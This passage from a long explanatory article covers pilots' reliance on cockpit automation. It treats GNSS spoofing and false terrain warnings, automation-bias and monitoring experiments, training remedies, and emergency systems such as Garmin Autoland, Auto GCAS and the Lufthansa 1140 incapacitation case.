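Bayes' theorem shows how false alarms weaken a warning. Let R stand for a real danger of hitting terrain and W for a warning. The probability that the danger is real, given a warning, is

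The probability that a terrain threat is real (R), given that a warning has sounded (W), is P(R | W) = P(W | R) × P(R) / [ P(W | R) × P(R) + P(W | not R) × P(not R) ].

Suppose, purely for illustration, that in a million flights two are heading for the ground and the system warns both crews. If it also gives two false warnings, half of all warnings are real. If spoofing then multiplies the false warnings by a thousand, only two of 2,002 warnings are real, or about 0.1 percent. The system still detects mountains as well as before, but a pilot who hears a warning would be right to doubt it. The likely result is what Parasuraman and Riley call disuse.

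Telling crews to ignore the warning everywhere would still be dangerous. Two aircraft in the million are still heading for the ground, and their crews would ignore the warning too. If half of these aircraft crashed as a result, that would add one accident per million flights. For comparison, IATA (2026) put the 2025 rate for all accidents at 1.32 per million flights.

A better rule takes account of where the aircraft is. Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 false warnings come in cruise, higher than any mountain. No warning there can be real, and the crew can confirm their height on the ordinary altimeter, which measures air pressure and doesn't need satellites. They can safely ignore those 1,800 warnings. Of the 202 warnings lower down, two are real, or about one in a hundred. Obeying all 202 means a hundred unnecessary climbs for each real escape, which is still worthwhile if an unnecessary climb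 usually leads only to a second approach.

Spoofing can also prevent a terrain warning by giving the system a false position, and rules about responding to warnings cannot help when none sounds. The absence of a warning is therefore less reassuring, and crews have less reason to notice this problem than a false warning.

### Procedures and backups

Before entering an affected area, crews can protect some systems by switching the clock to its internal time and, on aircraft that allow it, stopping the inertial system from using satellite positions. EASA advises them to check their position against ground beacons and the satellite time against another clock. In July 2026, it added standard phrases for telling controllers about interference.

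These measures give crews more to do on flights that may already be confusing. An FAA guide for pilots, excerpted in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), lists fatigue, mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed responses to alerts among the possible effects of interference. Pilots can't easily practice for interference because few simulators can reproduce it. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) also describes pilot training as inconsistent.

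Inertial navigation calculates an aircraft's position from the aircraft's movements. Its errors grow with time, so Murphy recommends it only for limited outages. If it has already incorporated a false satellite position, its calculated position may be wrong from the start.

Ground beacons don't have this problem, but some areas have few of them. European rules will restrict conventional navigation from 2030 in favor of methods that rely heavily on satellites. EASA is revising those rules, partly to keep ordinary instrument landing approaches available. According to the action plan, severe interference has also disrupted the flights that check the beacons' accuracy.

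IATA also wants controllers to have a system that warns them when an aircraft is too low. The system uses the pressure altitude from the transponder, so a false satellite altitude cannot affect it. But radar would have to supply the aircraft's position, because the position the aircraft broadcasts may be false. The controller would also have to notice the alert and pass it on to the pilots in time.

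### Better receivers

Boeing is working on updates to its receivers and terrain warning systems. Future receivers will use two frequencies and several constellations, and Murphy expects the first standard suitable for certifying them to be ready in early 2027. The draft standard requires receivers to recover after leaving the affected area. Galileo has begun to authenticate its signals, which lets a suitable receiver check where they came from. Engineers are also developing antennas that resist interference, but have not settled how to keep the position trustworthy while such an antenna adjusts itself. Murphy warns that satellite navigation can be made only so robust, so aircraft will still need other sources of position and time.

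Airlines can't quickly refit every type of aircraft. In June 2025, ministers from 13 European countries asked the European Commission to act, and EASA and EUROCONTROL published a joint action plan in March 2026. The plan aims for a common procedure for false terrain warnings in 2026, simulator training and receivers that recover properly by 2028, and aircraft that can detect spoofing themselves after 2030.

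### An unsafe condition?

EASA's July bulletin does not classify the interference as an "unsafe condition," the finding that would allow the agency to order changes to aircraft. The bulletin's recommendations are therefore voluntary, though EASA says orders may follow. Florian Guillermet, EASA's executive director, said that short-term measures such as raising pilots' awareness had contained the threat so far but that more was needed (Papageorgiou, 2026, *EASA-EUROCONTROL joint Action Plan for safe operations during GNSS interference*). Aviation Week's *Spoofing* reports that OPSGROUP's working group had called the danger to civil aircraft "extremely significant."

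Before Air France 447, safe landings hid crews' failure to use the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The very large number of safe landings that EASA can cite among affected flights may hide a similar problem, because the uncoordinated climbs show that some pilots are not responding to false warnings as the authorities would like. EASA is looking for such signs by asking for a report of every spoofing event. The case for mandatory training already seems strong, but the action plan contains only a commitment to assess it in the short term.

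On 14 May 2026, a King Air C90, a small twin-engined turboprop, had a fatal crash on approach to Ruidoso, New Mexico, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. The training company FlightSafety notes that the NTSB's preliminary report does not establish whether the jamming contributed.

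## Experiments and statistics on pilots' reliance on automation

In several of the accidents above, the crew had the information they needed on a display and did not use it. Investigators mostly study flights that went wrong, so their reports cannot show how often pilots miss such information or whether automation makes them miss it. Researchers have tried to find out with simulators, eye-tracking cameras and deliberately faulty equipment. Many of their participants were students, most of the pilot samples were small, and no simulator session can reproduce the years of trouble-free flying that come before a real failure.

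### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that automation makes people monitor less well. In two experiments, 40 people flew a simple simulation on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and had to catch any it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every 10 minutes for others.

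After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine performed consistently were substantially worse at catching its failures. For some of them the routine was consistently poor, so it seems that steady performance can make people less watchful even when it is bad. The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and people then caught the failures very efficiently however the routine performed. Complacency in this sense depends partly on how busy people divide their attention, which fits the Turkish Airlines crew near Amsterdam, who were reading a checklist as their speed fell.

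The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because the researchers had to make the routine fail far more often than any certified system does in order to measure anything in two hours. It also gives designers no obvious remedy, since they would not make a cockpit system less reliable every 10 minutes to keep pilots alert.

### Missed events and bad advice

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied what they called automation bias, which leads to two kinds of error. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the automation did not report it, and commission errors when they follow automated advice without checking it or despite better evidence against it.

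Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each tracked a target with a joystick and responded to 100 events shown on gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Events | Average correct without the aid | Average correct with the aid |
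|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 on which the aid gave wrong advice | About 6 | 2.1 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

(The figure of about 6 follows from the others by subtraction. On the six unannounced events, any response counted as correct.)

The students with the aid did better overall, although they missed on average 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while the others missed only 0.2. They gave about 11 more correct responses when the aid was right and about six fewer when it was silent or wrong. If errors made when the aid was silent or wrong counted twice as much as other errors, the students without the aid would have done better. In a cockpit, the failures that automation misses may well be the more dangerous ones.

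The students underrated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. They still relied on it too much, so telling pilots that a system is imperfect is unlikely to be enough to prevent this. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Another of Skitka's studies helps explain the commission errors. Seventy students read about an airliner whose computer reported a fire in one engine while its gauges pointed to the other. The students were told how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. They mostly chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that people who follow bad advice usually fail to check the contrary evidence rather than dismiss it. But choosing on paper, with both sources described side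 by side, is much easier than choosing in flight.

Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found that the pairs made about as many errors, even though both members were responsible for monitoring. Adding the word "Verify" to every piece of automated advice also made no difference. The second student in each pair had arithmetic problems to solve and no training in working as a crew, so the result does not show that a trained copilot is useless.

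Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested airline pilots who were used to computerized cockpits. The pilots made errors of both omission and commission. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), they shut down an engine because of a false alert, although they had said they would not. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of this, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But Mosier and colleagues found this link only after the experiment, and it may be that careful pilots both feel more accountable and check more.

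The pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signs that had not been there. In an accident investigation, a surviving pilot who honestly reports having checked an instrument may therefore be wrong, and what the pilot said beforehand about how they would react may be no more reliable.

### Where pilots look

The flight mode annunciator, or mode display, can prevent mode confusion only if pilots read it. In 2007 Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published a study in which they recorded the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots. Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines flew a simulator for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with an experimenter as the second pilot (Mumaw, 2000, *What's it doing now?*).

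*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review Sarter (2024) wrote for the FAA, describes a study in which pilots spent an average of 2.5 percent of their scanning on the mode display. Most of their attention went to what the aircraft was doing, such as its speed and altitude. Three times during the flight, the researchers made the display show the wrong mode. Between 10 and 12 pilots looked at the false indication each time, but only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that it was wrong.

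The test was harsh in that the aircraft's behavior did not change, so a pilot watching the speed and altitude saw no sign of trouble. In normal flying, a wrong mode eventually affects speed or altitude, though at San Francisco in 2013 the crew noticed the effect only about 200 feet above the ground. The study also provides little evidence of how well a real second pilot would have checked the first.

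Another study in Sarter's review recorded 418 mode changes. Pilots looked at the display within 10 seconds of 47 percent of the changes and after 10 to 20 seconds for another 13 percent. They never checked the remaining 40 percent. They were no better at checking changes they had made themselves than automatic ones. The pilot flying checked 56 percent of changes and the other pilot 65 percent. If they missed changes independently, both would miss about 15 percent. The real figure is probably higher, since the same burst of work can distract both pilots.

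Estimates of how much pilots look at the mode display vary with the method. Huettig and colleagues (1999) found that the pilot flying an Airbus A340 simulator looked at it 4.7 percent of the time. Dill and Young (2015) tested 10 airline crews at NASA and found that at least one of the two pilots was looking at it for about 12 percent of the flight. No study has established how much is enough. Diez and colleagues (2001) interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots in a simulator to ask what they remembered. The pilots recalled speed, altitude and position well. They knew that some mode was engaged but often could not name it.

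Eye-tracking cannot show for certain what a pilot has understood. As *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out, people can look at an indication without taking it in, and can know about one they have not looked at directly. A test in which something goes wrong is therefore more informative. In a Dutch simulator, researchers made the two pilots' airspeed readings slowly drift apart during flights by six A320 crews, who did not know this was planned. The more time pilots spent checking the other's display, the sooner they found the problem. This suggests that such checks are a useful habit, though six crews are too few to show how much they help.

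### Which skills fade

In 2014 Stephen Casner of NASA and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a 747-400 simulator to check Bainbridge's claim that unpracticed skills fade. They varied how much automation the pilots could use, introduced failures and graded the results. The pilots' hand flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the computers normally do for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills, like riding a bike, tend to last once learned well, while cognitive skills require people to stop and think.

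Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly an instrument approach by hand without flight directors. Long-haul pilots, who may make only a few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Casner's team judged whether pilots could still fly adequately, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured which group flew more precisely, so a long-haul pilot could be less accurate than a colleague and still fly adequately. Neither study followed the same pilots over time. Airlines don't assign pilots to fleets at random, and some of the difference may come from age, aircraft type or how pilots scan their instruments. In another experiment in Sarter's review, with 51 pilots from one European airline, long-haul pilots mostly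 looked from the central attitude display to another instrument and back, in a pattern like the spokes of a wheel. Short-haul pilots used triangular patterns almost as often as the spokes pattern. Those who used the spokes pattern followed the localizer less accurately than those who used triangles.

If Casner is right about which skills fade, an hour of hand flying with the map and flight directors on trains aircraft handling, the skill that needs practice least. The Air France 447 accident partly supports this, because the pilot's rough handling mattered less than his failure to work out what the aircraft was doing.

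### Surprise

Pilots have long practiced emergencies in simulators, usually knowing which one is coming. In a 2013 study, Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots stalls, wind shear and engine failures in a 747-400 simulator. Some events came in the form pilots know from their regular checks, and others unexpectedly. The pilots reacted promptly and similarly to the familiar form, but when the same events surprised them, their responses were slower and varied far more from pilot to pilot.

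This finding weakens the assumption that trained crews will respond promptly, which was behind the four seconds Boeing allowed for stopping MCAS. A crew that performs well in a scheduled check has shown that it knows the maneuver, but recognizing when to use it is harder. A simulator study of 18 pilots cannot provide a better estimate than four seconds, however, because even the surprised pilots knew they were in a study and that something was likely to happen.

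Stress adds to the differences between pilots. Vine and colleagues (2015) gave 16 regional airline pilots a simulated engine failure just after take-off. Those who felt that the situation exceeded their ability to cope scanned the instruments more randomly, were more easily distracted and flew less well. The study does not show whether this feeling impaired their flying, because flying badly could also have caused the feeling.

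### Trust that varies with the situation

These experiments treat reliance as something a person has more or less of. Two papers from 2025 instead describe it changing from one situation to the next, as calibrated trust requires.

Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, watched air traffic controllers at work in two British operations rooms and in training, and talked with 12 of them. The controllers use software that warns when aircraft may come too close. One said that at least half of the conflicts one tool showed for an aircraft about to climb were never real. Another thought a tool was right about 90 percent of the time and had learned where to be careful. Controllers also learned this from colleagues on the same shift. Procter and Rouncefield call these learned boundaries between more and less dependable behavior "trust contours," and conclude that an imperfect tool can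 be useful if controllers know its contours.

This is a convincing account of how people learn a tool's common weaknesses, but it is less reassuring about rare ones. A controller who sees several spurious alerts on every shift gets plenty of practice recognizing them, while most 737 pilots never had a false radio height close their thrust levers. The study also relies on controllers' own opinion of their judgment, and nobody checked whether the warnings they dismissed were false.

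*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses about 200 hours of test data, recorded between 2021 and 2023, from a two-seat light aircraft that can taxi, take off, fly and land without a pilot. Two test pilots and three engineers looked at videos and graphs of their own flights and rated, from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the system and how much trust they had needed to let it carry on. In the paper's model, a person intervenes when the trust needed exceeds the trust they have.

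The crew needed little trust in the system during taxiing and the most on landing. During take-off, the test pilot's hand hovered over the disconnect switch. Trust grew in level flight, where the system flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilots. Yet the pilots sometimes took over on the ground because it taxied too slowly. They also preferred to make certain violent test movements themselves, even though they knew the computer had finer control.

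Five of the seven authors work for Ribbit, the company that makes the system. A more basic problem is that participants worked out their past trust partly from their own body language and from when they had disconnected the autopilot, so the ratings cannot independently explain those actions. The ratings do show how differently a test crew behaves from an airline crew that has flown thousands of hours with automation. The test pilot was ready to take over at the moments when there would be least time to do so.

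### What automation has prevented

The risks of relying on automation don't mean that pilots would be safer without it. Airbus's accident statistics divide jet airliners into four generations, and each has had a lower rate of fatal accidents than the one before. The first generation had simple autopilots and dial instruments, the second had more integrated autopilots, the third added electronic displays and flight management systems, and the fourth added fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection.

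The better safety record of newer aircraft is not due to automation alone. They also have more reliable engines, and they came into service as training, weather forecasting and air traffic control were improving. Comparing aircraft generations over the same years removes some of these other influences, but newer aircraft still tend to belong to richer airlines that fly to better-equipped airports.

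A new aircraft type can have a lower accident rate than an old one simply because well-run airlines make a larger share of its flights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that well-run airlines have 0.1 fatal accidents per million flights and poorly run ones have 1, whichever aircraft they use. If well-run airlines make 95 percent of the flights in the new type and 60 percent of those in the old one, the new type will have 0.145 fatal accidents per million flights, about a third of the old type's 0.46, even though the two are equally safe.

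A better test is whether a technology reduces the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. Envelope protection should prevent many losses of control but few runway overruns. If losses of control fell much more than overruns in the fourth generation of aircraft, a general difference between airlines would be a poor explanation. Airbus reports especially large falls in losses of control among fly-by-wire aircraft, and in crashes into terrain among aircraft with modern displays and terrain warnings. Airbus has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells the newest generation, but the pattern is what one would expect if the equipment works.

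The statistics linking accidents to poor monitoring have similar weaknesses. Sarter notes that the NTSB stated in 1994 that inadequate monitoring contributed to more than 80 percent of accidents, and that the International Civil Aviation Organization found poor monitoring in half of 24 crashes into terrain. These figures have no comparison group. If pilots fail to check 40 percent of mode changes on ordinary flights, an investigator will find poor monitoring before many accidents, whether or not it caused them.

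For its 2013 report, an FAA working group on flight deck automation studied 46 accidents and major incidents, 734 voluntary reports and observers' records of more than 9,000 flights in normal operations. The group found that pilots regularly deal with equipment faults and other risks before they become serious, which accident statistics leave out. It also found weaknesses in hand flying, knowledge of automation modes and recovery from unusual attitudes.

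Kathy Abbott of the FAA, in an account published by the Flight Safety Foundation, said that "pilots sometimes abdicated too much responsibility to the automated system." She attributed this partly to airline policies that favored automation, which pilots took as a sign that the airline did not trust their flying. Some pilots also lacked the training or experience to feel comfortable flying by hand. The evidence shows that the problem exists at many airlines, but not how much risk it adds, because voluntary reports depend on who chooses to write them.

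### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most direct remedy is more hand flying. In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Its 2022 circular on flight path management covers monitoring and the choice of how much automation to use, as well as manual flying. Haslbeck and Hoermann's results support the policy, since the pilots with more recent practice flew more accurately. Casner's results suggest that pilots should sometimes turn off more than the autopilot, so that they also have to work out where they are and what comes next. Much of this practice is safer in a simulator, because hand flying in busy airspace takes up one pilot's attention and often part of the other's.

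Telling people to check the automation has worked poorly in experiments. In Skitka's study of pairs, some students were told that they could verify the aid's advice, some were told that they must, and some were taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong advice followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| "You can verify" | 3.84 |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 |
| Explanation of the two errors | 2.59 |

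Only the explanation made a statistically clear difference, and students who received it still followed more than 40 percent of the wrong advice. None of the training reduced omission errors. It is easier to teach people to question a message than to notice when something expected is missing, such as the rise in thrust at Amsterdam.

Training pilots to scan better may be difficult. Sarter, who also held focus groups with 12 aviation professionals, found wide agreement that monitoring should improve, but official guidance mostly describes the desired result without explaining how to achieve it. Some airlines are testing eye-trackers that show instructors where a trainee is looking. Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, in *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, found that successful pilots moved their attention to whichever display mattered for the problem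 they faced. They question whether anyone can identify a fixed pattern to teach. Pilots need to know what to look for, which depends on understanding the automation.

There is better evidence for making simulator training less predictable. Landman (2018) compared pilots who practiced in varied, unpredictable scenarios with others who had more standard training. Those with the varied training later handled an unexpected situation better, while the two groups did equally well in control tests without a surprise. This suggests that unpredictable training improved their ability to adapt rather than their flying in general. Regulators still require standardized checks because every pilot should face the same test, but airlines can vary the training between checks.

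In a later simulator experiment, Landman (2023) had one group of pilots fly into a stall themselves before recovering. The other group began from a frozen picture of a stall and had to recover as soon as it started moving. When both groups later faced a surprise stall, the first group pushed the nose down less aggressively but felt more time pressure. They also seemed better at recognizing the signs of a stall, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Landman concludes that the benefit of letting a stall develop in training is worth it, even though pilots practice a delay they should never allow in flight.

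All these studies measure performance in a simulator, usually soon after the training. Accidents are probably too rare to show whether the benefits last. If, for illustration, loss of control destroys one aircraft in every 10 million flights, an airline that makes 500,000 flights a year would expect one such accident every 20 years, and its accident record would not reveal whether it had halved the risk. Airlines could instead use the data they already record from ordinary flights to compare how precisely pilots fly by hand, and how often they continue unstable approaches, before and after a change in training.

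## Emergency automation and flying with one pilot

The pilots in these experiments were all awake and able to take over. Some automation is meant for emergencies in which no pilot can, such as when the only pilot has collapsed or a loss of cabin pressure has left the whole crew unconscious. Garmin's emergency Autoland takes over in light aircraft and small jets, and the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System does so in fighters. The records of both systems are relevant to a proposal to fly airliners with one pilot at the controls. So is a 2024 flight on which an ordinary autopilot flew an Airbus for ten minutes while the copilot, alone in the cockpit, was incapacitated.

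### Garmin's emergency Autoland

In October 1999 a Learjet crashed in South Dakota, killing the golfer Payne Stewart and five other people. It had lost cabin pressure, and its two pilots had not answered controllers for nearly four hours. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that this accident inspired Garmin's Autoland. Garmin began flight tests in 2014, made its first fully automatic landing in early 2016 and obtained certification in 2020. By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had the system (Daleo, 2026). These range from piston aircraft to twin-engine jets, and AIN (2026) quotes Garmin as saying that most demand is for small aircraft flown by one pilot.

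The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes three ways the system can start. A pilot or passenger can activate it by hand. If the aircraft is flying erratically, the system steadies it and checks whether the pilot responds. It makes the same check after an automatic emergency descent, which begins when the cabin pressure is too low. In the two automatic cases, it takes over only if nobody responds.

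Autoland then selects an airport with a published satellite approach based on the weather, wind and runway length, giving priority to airports with a control tower. The route avoids terrain, known obstacles, prohibited areas and significant weather. The system sets the transponder to the emergency code and broadcasts a Mayday on the last frequency the pilot selected and on 121.5 megahertz, the emergency frequency. After a 25-second pause, which gives controllers time to move other traffic, it announces "pilot incapacitation," the aircraft's position, the chosen runway and the minutes left until landing. It uses a synthetic voice and a map to tell passengers what will happen next. After touchdown, Autoland brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engines.

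It can do this at small airports that lack the radio beams used at Munich. But if it loses the satellite signal, it flies straight ahead and does not try to land until the signal returns. Jamming could therefore keep the aircraft in the air, and a false position could presumably mislead the system.

Autoland does not check notices about closed runways, detect vehicles on the runway or follow controllers' instructions. It cannot detect other aircraft and has no link to TCAS. It is not programmed to go around, so controllers have to clear other traffic out of its way.

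These limits are acceptable because the alternative is so bad. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that a flight that has lost its crew has a low chance of ending well. Passengers do sometimes land safely, as one did in a King Air C90A in 2024 after the pilot's fatal cardiac arrest, according to an NTSB finding reported by AIN. But regulators accepted Garmin's argument and let Autoland meet a lower standard of reliability than an airliner's automatic landing system, which needs two or three sets of equipment. Neither Garmin nor the FAA would say which requirements regulators had relaxed.

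Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained passenger would crash in 90 of every 100 emergencies and Autoland in one. Autoland would then prevent 89 crashes per 100 emergencies. A healthy crew dealing with a minor fault might crash once in 100,000 landings, so handing over to Autoland would make a crash a thousand times more likely. Crew incapacitation is therefore one of the conditions that define Autoland's operating envelope, and the flight manual supplement for the King Air B200 limits its use to emergencies caused by incapacitation.

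### The King Air near Denver

The first recorded activation of Autoland in service involved two pilots who, according to their company, were able to fly. On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 belonging to Buffalo River Aviation was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, with no passengers. The company says the cabin suddenly lost pressure at about 23,000 feet, the pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the emergency descent and Autoland engaged automatically. The pilots left Autoland on, and it landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Niles reports in *Autoland Crew 'Consciously' Let System Take Over* that the aircraft was already heading there.

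Officials have confirmed much less. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* quotes an FAA statement that the aircraft landed safely at about 2:20 p.m. with two people on board, after the pilot had lost communication with controllers and the emergency system had been activated, either by a person or automatically. The FAA said it was investigating, but neither it nor the NTSB appears to have published findings.

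Other evidence supports parts of the company's account. Fire officials told AOPA, the American private pilots' association, that nobody needed treatment. *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that the aircraft left for Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, which is low enough to fly without cabin pressure and so fits the reported fault. AvBrief's *New Recordings Include King Air Autoland Pilot Transmissions* describes messages on the emergency frequency, apparently from one of the pilots. In a recording that The Air Current also describes, a pilot explained that they could not use any other frequency. Someone else added that they would have to cancel Autoland to change it. This restriction probably explains the lost communication.

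The company also said that the pilots were prepared to resume control if anything went wrong. No official finding confirms this, and the way Autoland starts gives some reason to doubt it. According to the FAA, the system checks for a response after an emergency descent and activates only if it gets none. If the King Air's version works the same way, the pilots either ignored the check or missed it. Ignoring it would fit the company's statement that they "consciously elected" to use every available tool, but missing it would suggest that they were less ready to take over than the company claims.

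Aviation A2Z (2025) lists cloud, icing, high terrain and the unknown cause of the failure among the crew's reasons for leaving Autoland on. American rules let a captain depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires. The decision is easy to defend for the first few minutes, while the pilots were dealing with their masks and the fault, but harder to defend for the rest of the flight. Pilots need to know how a system can fail to supervise it, and the manual left out the fact that Autoland cannot go around. Because the pilots were silent on the normal frequencies, controllers and firefighters also prepared for an unconscious crew. Garmin could fix part of this by letting a conscious crew change the message and the frequency, and Straub said the company was learning from the event.

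The landing shows that Autoland can complete the whole sequence outside a test. If the pilots really left the controls alone, the fact that they were awake makes little difference to the technical result. But a system that failed half the time would have had an even chance of succeeding on this flight, so the evidence for Autoland's reliability still comes almost entirely from Garmin's own trials. The flight also does not show whether a frightened passenger would find the button in time.

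### A fighter that pulls up by itself

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control for only a few seconds. Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, explains that the system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Fighters already had ground warnings, but a warning works only if the pilot acts on it, and a pilot who has blacked out under high g-forces cannot. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011) argued in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* that any further large reduction in accidents would require a system that takes control, flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control to the pilot.

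Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists three requirements that the system must satisfy, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. It must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. It must let the pilot fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation, and activate only when a collision is otherwise unavoidable.
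3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions ranks last among the requirements, even though it is the system's purpose. The system should not attempt a recovery that would itself be dangerous. MCAS would have failed the first requirement.

The second requirement is the reason Auto GCAS waits until the last moment. An aircraft pulling out of a dive loses a height of roughly

h = V² (1 − cos γ) / [ g (n − 1) ],

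where V is its speed, γ the angle of the dive, g the acceleration due to gravity and n the load factor during the pull. As an example, take a speed of 250 meters per second (about 490 knots), a dive of 30 degrees and a pull of 5 g. The aircraft loses about 210 meters, or 700 feet. It is descending at about 410 feet per second, so a pilot who needs two seconds to react to a warning uses up another 820 feet before the pull begins. A warning would have to sound above 1,500 feet, while an automatic system could wait until about 700, plus a margin for rolling upright and for errors in the map. A pilot who planned to pull out at 1,200 feet would hear the warning on every attack, but the automatic system would never interrupt. Pilots are presumably more willing to leave such a system switched on.

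The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. In May 2016, for example, it recovered an F-16 whose pilot was unconscious (Kamlet, 2016, *NASA collision avoidance system saves unconscious F-16 Pilot*). The laboratory attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to flying into terrain and estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of those accidents. That estimate comes from an organization that helped develop the system. The count of saves is more convincing, because the system waits so long to act that the pilot rarely still has time to recover alone.

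Auto GCAS gives an unconscious pilot time to wake up, but it does not land the aircraft, which would eventually run out of fuel if the pilot did not wake up.

### Lufthansa 1140

On 17 February 2024, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was flying from Frankfurt to Seville at 35,000 feet with 205 people on board. The captain went to the lavatory, and the copilot had a seizure 36 seconds after the door closed. *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2025), by Spain's accident investigators, CIAIAC, reconstructs the next ten minutes.

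| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:31:30 | The captain leaves the cockpit. |
| 10:32:06 | The copilot's seizure begins. |
| 10:32:15 | The copilot accidentally switches off one of the seven flight control computers. |
| 10:32:19 | He starts pressing hard on the right rudder pedal, with a force that reaches 488 newtons. |
| 10:34:11 | The autopilot turns to follow the planned route. |
| 10:34:51 | A controller starts calling the aircraft. Three calls get no answer. |
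| 10:39:27 | The captain begins trying the normal door code, which fails five times. |
| 10:41:52 | The captain enters the emergency code. |
| 10:42:04 | The copilot opens the door from inside, pale and sweating, and the captain gets in. |

The captain diverted to Madrid and landed about 20 minutes later. The copilot's illness had never caused symptoms before, so medical examinations could not have revealed it.

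The rudder input rolled the aircraft by 5 degrees and changed its heading by 2 degrees before the autopilot corrected it. To disconnect the autopilot, a pilot has to push the pedal more than 10 degrees from its trimmed position, which takes between 450 and 500 newtons. The copilot pushed with a force in that range. The investigators found three other flights on which a suddenly incapacitated pilot had moved the controls involuntarily, and on two of them the autopilot disconnected. A second pilot was present each time and took over at once.

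If the autopilot had disconnected on the A321, the flight control computers would still have resisted a stall, but nobody would have been steering. The cockpit door was another weak point. During the seizure, the copilot had knocked the weather radar control, which is on the same pedestal between the seats as the switch that can keep the door locked even after someone enters the emergency code.

The controller noticed the silence but was not alarmed, because another Lufthansa aircraft had just called the next sector and the controller mistook it for the missing one. Nobody outside the cockpit realized anything was wrong until the captain came back.

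The investigators concluded that a second authorized person in the cockpit, usually a member of the cabin crew, could have raised the alarm and opened the door. EASA had recommended this arrangement in 2015, after a Germanwings copilot locked out the captain and deliberately crashed the plane. Some airlines objected that it created greater security risks than it removed, and in 2016 EASA let each airline decide based on its own risk assessment. Lufthansa adopted the practice but later dropped it after concluding that it did not improve safety. CIAIAC recommended that EASA have airlines reassess the risk of leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit. According to Bernama's *Lufthansa Jet Flown by Autopilot After Pilot Faints in Cockpit* (2025), Lufthansa also investigated the incident but did not disclose the results.

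### Could automation replace the second pilot?

The aviation industry has proposed two ways of flying airliners with fewer pilots. In extended minimum crew operations, one pilot would fly during cruise while the other slept or rested. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole flight alone. EASA cited potential safety and efficiency gains, and the industry's needs, as reasons to study both. If one pilot were enough in cruise, two could cover a long flight. Air France 447 carried three so that one could rest while two stayed at the controls.

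Lufthansa 1140 offers only limited support for the proposal. The automation flew the aircraft safely on its own for ten minutes in the phase of flight where the proposal would apply, but the captain was awake, a few steps away and due back soon. A pilot sleeping through a planned rest might not have returned for hours.

If λ is the chance per hour that a lone pilot is suddenly incapacitated, and q is the chance that the automation then fails to save the aircraft, the risk of losing the aircraft is λ × q per hour. CIAIAC cites an estimate that a group of 10,000 pilots would have about 0.25 seizures a year, which is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per pilot per hour if spread evenly over the year. Seizures alone would therefore exceed the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour that regulators set for a catastrophic equipment failure, unless something else saved the aircraft. In the same European study, heart and circulatory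 conditions caused nearly twice as many incapacitations as neurological ones.

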